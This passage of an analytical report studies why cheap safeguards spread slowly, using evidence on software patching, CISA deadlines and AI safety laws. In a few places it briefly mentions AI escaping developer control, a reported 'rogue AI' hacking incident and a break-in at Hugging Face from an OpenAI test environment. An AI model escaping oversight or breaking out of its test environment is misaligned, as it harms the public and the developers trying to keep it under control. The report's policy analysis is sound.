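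In the adoption condition, N is close to zero for a patch. Competitive and coordination costs are usually small too, because customers rarely know which version of a program a company runs, and a company can install a patch without asking its rivals. X therefore consists mainly of integration and attention costs.

### A free update and 150,000 organisations

*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) followed more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018. All of them used Apache, a free program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers. The Internet Archive saves copies of websites, and web servers often report their software version along with the page, so the researchers could see which version an organisation was running at a given date. Over the period, Apache's maintainers released 115 updates, and 28 severe flaws came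 to light.

In an average month, 57% of the organisations ran a version with a severe flaw that a newer, free version had already fixed. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary of the study, puts the share at 68% when known severe flaws without a fix are also counted. Most of the exposure therefore came from organisations that had not updated.

An earlier draft of the study, *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024), describes how slowly one fix spread. In July 2006 Apache released updates that repaired a severe flaw. The share of organisations running a version with a severe flaw that an update already fixed peaked at 92%, then fell by only 1.7 percentage points a month. Three years later it was still above 30%.

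A version number is an imperfect measure of whether a server is vulnerable. Attackers can exploit some flaws only on servers with particular settings. Some Linux distributors also add security fixes to an old version without changing its number, so a server that looks vulnerable may be safe. The true share of vulnerable servers was therefore probably below 57%, though the error would have to be very large for the problem to be negligible.

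The table shows which traits went with running a version that had a severe, fixable flaw.

| Trait | Chance of a severe, fixable flaw |
|---|---|
| Website hosted in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud | 10.9 to 19.9 percentage points lower |
| New to Apache | 3.3 to 4.7 points lower |
| IT work outsourced | Lower, but the estimates are less certain |
| Large organisation | Higher |
| Busy website | 2.6 to 5.0 points higher |
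| Finance, healthcare or government | No consistent difference |
| Recent data breaches in the same state or industry | No difference of practical importance |
| Revenue, or a stock-market listing | No significant difference |

For an organisation that would otherwise have had a 57% chance of such a flaw, cloud hosting would bring the chance down to between 37% and 46%. Cloud companies do some of the maintenance for their customers, which makes updating easier. The link also held within the same organisation over time, so careful organisations choosing the cloud can't fully explain it. But moving a website often means installing a fresh copy of the server software, which may account for part of the benefit.

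Busy websites have more to lose from an attack, but they are also harder to interrupt for an update. They had more old flaws than less busy sites, which suggests that the inconvenience of updating outweighed the danger of an attack. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues conclude that policies to make patching easier would probably achieve more than policies to make organisations worry about attacks.

Differences between the updates are better evidence for this, because the maintainers, not their customers, decided what went into each one. The same organisation installed a fix 3.2 times as fast when it came as a small update to the version already in use as when it came as part of a major new version. If an organisation has a 5% chance each month of installing a major version, it has about a 26% chance of installing it within six months. At 3.2 times the rate, the chance is about 63%.

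Organisations installed updates at a rate 8% to 19% higher for each additional severe flaw repaired, but 6% to 9% lower for each additional minor flaw, even though repairing more flaws should make an update more valuable. Minor repairs probably slowed installation because a bigger update has more ways to break something.

Cost still leaves much of the variation unexplained. Some organisations were persistently quick to update and others persistently slow, and their size, industry and website did not explain the difference. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues suggest that culture, other technology and relations with suppliers may explain it. Whether someone was responsible for updates may also matter, but version numbers don't show this.

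### Inside a health service

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) gives a much closer view of patching inside organisations. An Australian state health agency had hired an American multinational to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. Staff from eight teams met every two weeks and tracked the patching jobs in a spreadsheet. The researchers observed 66 of the meetings and analysed the spreadsheet's entries from October 2016 to May 2021.

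Of the 189 finished jobs whose timeliness could be judged, 132 were late. With only 268 entries, the spreadsheet can't have listed every patch on 1,500 servers. It may have contained mostly the awkward ones, but the late jobs still show where patching gets delayed.

| Step | Time allowed | Share of late jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the patch and download it | 2 days | 16%, together with the next step |
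| Scan the servers and set priorities | 1 week | |
| Test the patch | 1 week | 15% |
| Install it | 2 weeks | 54% |
| Check that everything still works | 1 month | 15% |

The longest delays were in testing, and in scanning and setting priorities, rather than in installation. Late jobs in those stages took an average of 3.6 months longer than they should have.

Dissanayake and colleagues counted 417 instances of nine causes, or about three for each late job. Poor coordination accounted for 24.9% of them, and late information or other inputs from another team or a supplier for 16.8%. The remaining 58.3% was divided among seven causes:

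- the complexity of the patches
- the limits of the tools
- work that only a skilled person could do
- poor planning or execution
- the organisations' own approval rules and calendars
- too few staff or too little equipment
- restrictions on taking a service offline

These are counts and not hours, so a common cause may have cost less time than a rarer one.

In June 2018 the teams noted that some servers needed a newer version of Internet Explorer, a job that should have taken a week. In September one team had to approve a price quote, and in October somebody still had to confirm the approval. The job closed after 11 months. In another case, a backup slowed the server down during the hours set aside for patching. Staff suggested moving the patching to the morning, and five weeks later they were still waiting for the business side to reply.

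Restarting a server interrupts service, so hospitals had to agree to a time. Some patches required several restarts and did not fit in the usual four-hour slot. When the agency froze all changes for a few weeks, the contractor's staff spent 15 to 20 hours a month redoing the schedule.

The "coordination" that Dissanayake and colleagues describe took place between teams that served the same hospitals. The delays therefore reflect the work of integration and the demands on staff attention, not the difficulty of getting rivals to agree. Outsourcing helped only a little in the Apache study, possibly because the contractor supplied skilled people but the customer still had to approve every interruption.

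Some jobs stalled because nobody knew who was handling the next step or whom to call about an error. One of the teams' remedies was to assign each job to a named person and record the name in the spreadsheet. The researchers describe 17 such remedies but did not measure how much time any of them saved.

Equifax had a similar problem much higher in the company. Nurse quotes its chief information officer describing patching as a responsibility "six levels down" from him. The company relied on individual software developers to notice that a patch existed.

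### What does a warning achieve?

An organisation may leave a patch uninstalled because it doesn't know its machines need one. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested this after Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014 and let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. About three weeks later, they identified roughly 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They randomly split the machines' operators into two groups and emailed one group first.

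*The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) reported that after a little over a week, 39.5% of the machines whose operators had been emailed about the flaw were patched, compared with 26.8% of those whose operators had not. The email led to one extra repair for about every eight machines. That is a very good result for a message that costs almost nothing to send, especially as Heartbleed had already been in the news for weeks. But about 60% of the machines in the emailed group remained vulnerable.

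General news of breaches seems to prompt less patching than a specific warning. In the Apache study, news of data breaches in an organisation's own state or industry made no practical difference to its software flaws. An operator who reads about a breach elsewhere still has to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable, whereas the Heartbleed email identified the affected machine and the flaw.

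Nurse's review gives several reasons why an organisation that knows about a flaw may still leave it unpatched. It may lack staff or money, or have no complete list of its devices and programs. For some systems, the supplier has stopped producing patches. In one industry survey that Nurse cites, 72% of respondents had left patches uninstalled because they found it hard to decide which to install first. Regulators, business partners and, for US agencies, government deadlines encourage patching. The review collects reasons from many sources without measuring how much each one matters, and some of its figures come from industry surveys.

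### When waiting makes sense

Patches sometimes do more damage than the attacks they are meant to prevent. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed computers around the world and shut down systems at hospitals, airlines and banks. Nurse cites an estimate that the outage cost $5.4 billion in the United States alone.

Most patch failures have ordinary causes. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) lists several ways a sound patch can cause trouble. A program that checks its inputs more strictly may reject data it used to accept. A fix to how a program handles memory can change its timing. A new version of one component may require new versions of several others. Companies commonly test a patch to an ordinary software package for two to six weeks before they rely on it.

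A delay of that length can be a good decision. Suppose a company that installs a patch on the first day has a 2% chance of an outage costing $100,000. If it waits two weeks while other users find the patch's faults, the chance of an outage falls to 0.5%, which saves $1,500 in outage costs on average. If an attack would cost the company $1 million, waiting is cheaper on average as long as the chance of an attack in those two weeks is below 0.15%.

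For most flaws the chance is probably lower than that. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count by the security company VulnCheck of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate for flaws of all kinds. The risk to any one company in a given fortnight is smaller still.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the chance of an attack might be 1%, and waiting would cost $10,000 on average to save $1,500. If the attack would also cost the company's customers $9 million, waiting benefits society only when the chance of an attack is below 0.015%. A company that ignores those losses will wait too long even if it calculates its own risk perfectly. Somebody also has to install the patch early for others to learn from the experience.

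Sensible caution cannot explain all the delay, because organisations are also slow to repair flaws that attackers are known to use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists these flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises data from 13,000 organisations, which had fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days from another source, so estimates of the delay vary with the source and method.

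The percentage may have fallen because organisations had more flaws to patch, not because they made less effort. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16 over the same period. Thirty-eight per cent of 11 is about four, and so is 26% of 16. Multiplying a median by an overall percentage is crude, but the result suggests that organisations repaired about as many flaws as before. Verizon's Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, no longer tells organisations to patch faster, which he now calls impossible. He wants them to put more effort into defences such as dividing up their networks, so that an intruder can reach less.

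### The outages of November 2026

Researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency told organisations to install the patches at once, or to take the affected systems offline if they couldn't.

On 17 November the NSA's classified network went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, because some systems had not come back up as expected afterwards. The NSA told some staff at its headquarters to arrive at staggered times. It said its critical work had continued and described the problem as a temporary degradation during routine maintenance.

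This was the last of seven major outages in six days, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. Others hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to stop flights nationwide. Officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, though many people suspected a common cause. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the outages were separate failures associated with maintenance and technical changes. The article also relays a claim by two unnamed people that most of the outages seemed linked to rapid patching.

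The explanations on record for these failures differ. The FAA's trouble began when routine maintenance set off a flood of traffic that overwhelmed older routers. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) adds that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware, and Microsoft blamed a problem during an earlier increase in network capacity. The NSA's failure is the only one that an official has publicly linked to flaws AI helped find.

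One outage shows that an urgent patch can break things even at an organisation with exceptional technical skill, which had itself urged everyone else to hurry, but it can't establish how often this happens. The FAA and Microsoft cases are less directly relevant. Engineers at companies and agencies constantly have to change working systems, and a manager who remembers that week has a reason to postpone the next change, whether or not it is a security patch.

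### Can people keep up with AI?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but people still do much of the work of repairing them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to search important software for flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers.

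| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports and patched 12% of the reported flaws. As with Heartbleed, telling people was the easy part.

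VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 repairs, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every patch that Anthropic knows of, even where the maintainers never answered its report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products in the same article. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, about seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

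Some of that backlog is new, since Anthropic opened a scanning service to open-source projects in October and many of the reports were only weeks old. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

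Maintainers also have to check reports that turn out to be wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by early November. According to VulnCheck, they had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and they had yet to assess the other nine. If each of the 19 took two hours to check, the maintainers would have spent 38 hours on them without repairing anything. Anthropic could have checked more of the reports first, but it describes human review as the slowest step in its process.

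Companies that scan their own programs have fixed flaws faster. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic service for businesses, customers used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code. They could assign an engineer and approve the change themselves, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in a volunteer's project can only ask for a fix.

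A maintainer's patch still has to reach the machines that need it. The security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and a working repair inside a large company, according to Help Net Security. This estimate is rough because it adds up typical delays instead of tracking individual patches.

### Known flaws and unseen dangers

AI safeguards often meet the same integration and ownership problems as patches. Checking the internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests was a simple job without a clear owner between two organisations, much like the entries in the health agency's spreadsheet.

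AI fixes should be easier to roll out in some ways, because most people use models that run on the developer's own computers. The developer can add a safeguard once and protect every user, much as a cloud company can update software for its customers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is more like an organisation that runs its own Apache server. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make people replace the old one.

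The 57% figure is weak evidence of how many AI developers will adopt a given safeguard. For most of the 150,000 organisations, the web server was a minor tool that someone had set up years before, whereas a leading AI company's model is its main product and has highly skilled engineers working on it.

Patches also repair flaws that someone has already found. A security team can usually reproduce the flaw, look up whether attackers are using it and check that the patch works. Some AI safeguards also address known problems, such as the sycophancy tests OpenAI added after a visible failure. Others are meant to prevent disasters that have never happened, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a figure like VulnCheck's 1.3%.

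Patching is easier to justify than an AI safeguard in one respect, because experts had confirmed the flaws and rated them as severe. Organisations still took months to install the free repairs. Managers have less reason to adopt a safeguard that takes as much work to integrate but protects against an unseen danger. AI developers also learn less by waiting. A company that delays a patch for two weeks learns from other people's installations whether the patch is safe, but a developer that waits for proof that an AI could cause a catastrophe may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

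## What has made cheap safeguards spread?

Organisations that leave free patches uninstalled for months sometimes install them faster when they have a deadline. US federal agencies have had deadlines since November 2021 for fixing flaws that attackers already use, and they fix more of those flaws on time than other organisations do. But deadlines mainly help when managers would otherwise postpone the work. They do nothing to stop customers leaving for a rival, so obstacles of that kind need other remedies.

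| Cost | Remedy | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Legal duty on all rivals | EU rule on marking AI text | Three more developers began marking within about four months |
| Attention | Deadlines and named owners | US directive on patching | Agencies fix more flaws on time than others |
| Integration | Shared tools and defaults | Cloud hosting | Fewer servers with old, severe flaws |
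| Coordination | Joint standard | Marks on AI images | OpenAI adopted a rival's watermark |

Most of these results come from comparisons that weren't randomised, so they could have other explanations. The payments to workers in Sialkot and the Heartbleed emails were both tested in randomised experiments.

A remedy achieves little if it addresses the wrong obstacle, as happened with free screening software in the DNA industry. In Anthropic's hacking evaluations, the companies only needed to decide who should test the internet connection. A law binding every AI developer would have been a poor way to get that done, since no customer would have left over the test.

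### Deadlines for flaws already in use

The federal deadlines came from CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*, a compulsory order to civilian agencies that exempts national security systems. It created a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. To be listed, a flaw must have an official identification number, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear fix. CISA updates the list within 24 hours of learning of such evidence.

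Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its number dated from before 2021. CISA gives no waivers, and an agency that can't repair a machine in time has to take it off the network, so managers can't put off repairs to old systems that are hard to fix.

The directive also gave each agency 60 days to update its patching procedures, decide who was responsible for what and set up a way to track progress. Agencies then had to report to CISA, eventually through an automated dashboard. There were no penalties for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so fear of a fine can't explain the results.

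With the list, agencies also have less to attend to at once, because they can deal first with the flaws attackers have used. By CISA's count, these are fewer than 4% of known flaws, or fewer than 6,400 in a database of 160,000.

The most detailed outside figures come from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), written for Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. The study covers more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the flaws listed in the catalog.

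| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to repair a flaw | 174 days if listed, 621 days if not |
| Critical flaws | Listed ones repaired 2.6 times as fast |
| High-severity flaws | Listed ones repaired 1.8 times as fast |
| Medium-severity flaws | Almost no difference |
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline | 53.6% fixed on time at federal agencies, 34.2% elsewhere |

The difference between 174 and 621 days exaggerates the effect of the list. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and news of an attack would have prompted some repairs even without the list. Most of these organisations also had no duty to follow it.

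Comparing agencies with other organisations is more useful, because anyone can read the list and its deadlines but only agencies have to obey them. Across all deadlines, agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. If both averages describe the same cases, agencies met about 39% of the deadlines and other organisations about 24%. The duty seems to have helped a good deal, but agencies still missed most of their deadlines.

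Agencies might have been quicker than other organisations even without the directive. A second comparison partly addresses this by tracking changes over time. According to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek, the number of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. If the number at federal agencies had also fallen by only 31%, they would have had about two and a half times as many long-open flaws as they did. The figures come from CISA, which ran the programme, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

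Agencies also got help from shared tools. Goldstein (2023), then a senior CISA official, told Congress in *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance* that CISA could now see flaws across 102 agencies in real time, whereas it once had to request the data manually. When a flaw was found in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, CISA staff could tell within minutes how widely agencies used it. Goldstein argued that central services are cheaper and more effective than having more than 100 agencies each manage alone. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to shared tools, which reduce the work of integration, and the published figures don't separate this from the effect of the deadlines.

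### The 2026 replacement

CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June. It sets deadlines based on whether the machine faces the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst cases, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. In the least serious cases, the fix can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

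Earlier federal patching deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Under the new directive, 1% of flaws at one agency that CISA examined would need a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. CISA hopes the directive will create no extra work overall.

Sorting flaws this way fits the earlier arithmetic on when to delay a patch. But three days leaves little time for testing, which makes outages like the NSA's more likely. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet such a deadline, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so results will come later.

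### Laws on safety frameworks and incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The text that METR quotes also requires them to "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding.

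National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that California's law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office an assessment of the risks of using their models, normally every three months. The law sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and penalties of up to $1 million.

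New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers safety frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so we can't yet tell from it whether such a duty works. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code specifies what the framework must contain more exactly than California's law does. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The regulator can test against these levels, though outsiders may see less of a framework written for the AI Office than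 of one published on a website.

Most of the safety policies predate the laws. The 12 companies that METR counted had all published theirs before California's SB 53 took effect. In a passage of the law reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of compliance examples, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. They justified the law on the grounds that not all developers reported enough, or in a consistent form.

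The laws led to new documents. On 19 December 2025, 13 days before the deadline, Anthropic announced a separate framework for SB 53 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

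Having two documents has advantages for both the public and the company. The company can't quietly abandon what it has promised under the law, and it can still experiment with stricter rules in the voluntary policy. But it also has a reason to keep the legal document modest and put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries no fine.

There is much less evidence that practice has changed. SB 53 requires a company to describe its own approach and follow it, but largely lets the company decide how strict that approach should be. By mid-2026, with the law in force, four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. OpenAI still had no written rule on notifying outside bodies of serious incidents, although California's reporting duty had begun in January. Companies may have improved their testing or internal reporting in ways that only the state can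 see, because their quarterly risk assessments go to a state office and not to the public.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53's reporting duty did not apply to OpenAI's July hacking incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. A company can fully comply with a reporting law without having to report an event that most people would call serious.

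The fines are also small for companies of this size. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and its maximum fine under the EU's marking rule would be about 1,500 times that amount. A $1 million fine could still be enough to get a cheap safeguard adopted. The firm in the first worked example was $200,000 short of adopting, so a 20% chance of the fine would cover the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains $2.2 million by skipping the safeguard, so a single $1 million fine, even if certain, would not change its decision.

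Wiener himself said in February that it was too soon to judge the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the law is threatened by President Trump's December 2025 order, which seeks a single national AI policy in place of state rules. Companies have less reason to reorganise their work around a duty that may not last, as American DNA providers found when the rules on screening changed.

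### Contracts, courts and insurers

A large customer can impose a safeguard through its contracts without a new law. CISA's directives don't bind government contractors directly, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that agencies must review their contracts and work out what to change. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, goes further and requires the services it covers to adopt matching rules on security flaws by 7 December 2026. A cloud company would probably find it awkward to patch quickly for the government and slowly for everyone else, so private customers may benefit too. The funding condition for DNA buyers relies on the same kind of pressure.

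Liability raises s, the share of the harm that a company bears itself. California's SB 53 does little to raise it, because the law's supporters gave up liability provisions to get it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The state is now trying to hold OpenAI liable in court. It sued the company on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

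If the state wins, leaving a test environment open could become much more expensive for every developer in California. So far, the suit shows only that a developer can face a claim of this kind. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents before the state sued, so the suit can't have prompted those promises. The break-in is a more likely cause.

An insurer could also raise s by charging careless developers higher premiums. It would first have to identify them, and most AI safeguards are hard to inspect from outside.

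### What can go wrong with a rule

A rule can keep a poor measure in use after people have found a better one. The patching directive ran this risk because its basic duty lasted four and a half years, but CISA limited the risk by updating the list, which it could do daily, and by soon changing the deadlines too. Edwards found that the usual deadline rose from two weeks to three in early 2022. CISA will also remove a flaw from the list if the patch does more damage than the flaw would. The new directive requires CISA to reassess the deadlines every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

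The new criteria also have gaps. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) notes that they give machines at the edge of a network priority over those further inside. CISA's reason is that intruders who get inside usually rely on stolen passwords and weak settings, which patches don't fix. Some experts also want agencies to consider forecasts of which flaws attackers will use next. If a legislature had written the four criteria into a statute, it would have to amend the statute to take that advice. It is safer to put the duty in the law and the technical details in a document that a regulator can revise, as the EU did with its code. The drawback is that the regulator can then relax the details just as easily.

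A second complaint is that rules reward paperwork. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", while managing catastrophic risk takes proven capabilities and verified compliance. This is largely right. SB 53 has no section on outside audits, unlike SB 1047, the earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. A published framework can also lack substance, and Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework.

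Documents are still useful to anyone who wants to go further. Stelling and colleagues point out that regulators can compare frameworks to find gaps, and companies building on a model can judge what risks they are taking on. When a company writes down what it will test, it is also easier to notice if the test doesn't happen. But a rule works better when someone can check the result directly. Bitsight could see from outside whether a federal machine was still vulnerable, regardless of the agency's written procedures.

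Small firms may suffer most from a rule because much of the cost is fixed, like the specialist's salary in the DNA example. At SB 53's $500 million threshold, that salary would be only 0.03% of revenue. The threshold spares smaller firms the expense, but it also exempts any that build a dangerous model, and it doesn't help those that want to adopt a safeguard but can't afford the staff. Edwards found that organisations with more employees repaired listed flaws faster, probably because they knew more about their machines and had a plan for fixing them. Small developers may need shared tools like those CISA gave the agencies before a duty would do them much good.

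### Questions to answer before proposing a safeguard

Someone proposing a cheap safeguard can usually find out which drawbacks will block it by asking the people it would affect. The internet check for Anthropic's hacking tests is an example.

- **Who does the work?** If another team or company has to do it, the proposer needs that team's estimate. Here, Anthropic's testing partners would run the check before every evaluation.
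- **Who owns it afterwards?** The answer should be a person with the authority to enforce the safeguard. Here, one named person should be able to stop a test that fails the check.
- **What does it break?** This covers false alarms, delays and outages. A failed check would hold up an evaluation, perhaps close to a launch, and managers should agree beforehand that the evaluation will wait.
- **What does a rival gain by skipping it?** For this check, almost nothing, so a company can adopt it alone. If the answer is customers or revenue, the proposer should look for a rule or contract term that binds the rivals too.
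- **How could anyone check?** A saved record of each failed attempt to reach an outside address would let an auditor confirm that the check ran. If nobody outside the company can tell whether a safeguard is in use, a law requiring it will mostly produce documents.

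## Is a cheap fix worth working on if it may never be adopted?

A company can have good reason to turn down a safeguard even when it knows who would build it, who would own it and what it would break. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on a fix has to allow for the chance that companies will reject it for good reasons, as well as the chance that they will reject it carelessly, because the fix goes unused either way.

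### When refusing makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, defended computer users who ignore security advice, a habit that experts often complain about. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours recovering from it. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so a precaution that everyone must take daily is worthwhile only if it takes less than a second each time.

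Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar calculation for real security advice. He estimated that fraud at PayPal came to about 13 cents a year per active user, which would pay for about a minute of the user's time at the American minimum wage. Choosing a strong, different password for every site takes far longer. He concluded that much security advice, if people followed it, would do more harm than the attacks. His argument defends ignoring such advice as good for society and not just for the user, because he compared the total effort with the total losses, including those that banks refunded.

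Small burdens also add up. One US government site offered users 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Herley thinks people have a limited "effort budget" for security, and once they use it up, they can follow a new tip only by dropping an old one.

An AI developer may be in the same position. Each person proposing a safeguard can truthfully say that it slows work by only 1%, but a developer that adopts forty such safeguards keeps 0.99 to the power of 40, or 67%, of its original speed, so a 12-month project takes 18 months.

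The fortieth safeguard may also achieve much less than the first. Suppose each safeguard stops 10% of whatever danger the others leave. The first removes 10% of the original danger and the fortieth only 0.16%. A company with 39 safeguards in place could reasonably refuse one more, even if it is as well designed as the rest. No company in the audits described earlier seems close to that point, but a safety team with little goodwill may exhaust it after three or four requests. Reducing how much each safeguard slows work helps a great deal, since forty safeguards that each slow it by 0.1% would leave 96% of the original speed.

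A company may also reject a fix because it knows the fix is weak. Fowlie and colleagues found that the free insulation in Michigan had an average return of about −7.8% a year, even counting the social benefit of lower emissions. On average, then, refusals saved the public money, whatever the families' reasons. An engineer who has watched a safeguard fail on real traffic may have equally good grounds for refusing it, and outsiders who have seen only the published results may mistake the refusal for indifference.

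Herley's method doesn't always favour refusal, though. It allowed only a second a day because the harm was both rare and small, but it can justify a large expense against a rare harm that is enormous, such as the $100 billion disaster in the first worked example.

### Right for the company, wrong for the public

A company can calculate correctly and still leave the public worse off, because it counts only its own losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

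The model measures risk as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race. If the three companies decided together, they would accept one more month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company deciding alone would require a reduction of at least 0.083, or 33 times as much.

Impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of that 0.083. Another 0.005 arises because each company bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the prize for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. A safeguard that took a month and cut the hazard by 0.05 would make all three companies better off if all three adopted it, yet each would refuse it on its own. Even if the companies decided jointly, they would leave out losses to everyone else, so the public would accept a month's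 delay for an even smaller cut in the hazard.

Forty safeguards that each slow work by 1% would stretch the 18 months to about 27. Under a common rule, the companies in Gan's model would choose to take 69 months. The added delay from the safeguards may be a good reason for one company to refuse them, but it is much smaller than the delay the companies would choose together.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, and the model therefore can't show how strong competition really is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a company acting alone demands about 7 times the joint figure instead of 33 times.

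### Telling the explanations apart

Unlisted costs, harm that falls on others and plain inattention can all produce the same refusal. They predict different reactions when something changes.

| Change | Unlisted costs | Harm falls on others | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full cost falls | Adoption rises | Adoption rises only if the cost drops below the company's own small stake | Little change |
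| Someone points out the problem | Little change | Little change | Adoption rises quickly |
| A rule binds every rival | Resistance fades if the cost was lost customers, but not if it was engineering | Companies do the minimum | Companies comply with little complaint |
| The rule lapses | Use falls, unless the cost was mostly in setting up | Use falls | Use continues |

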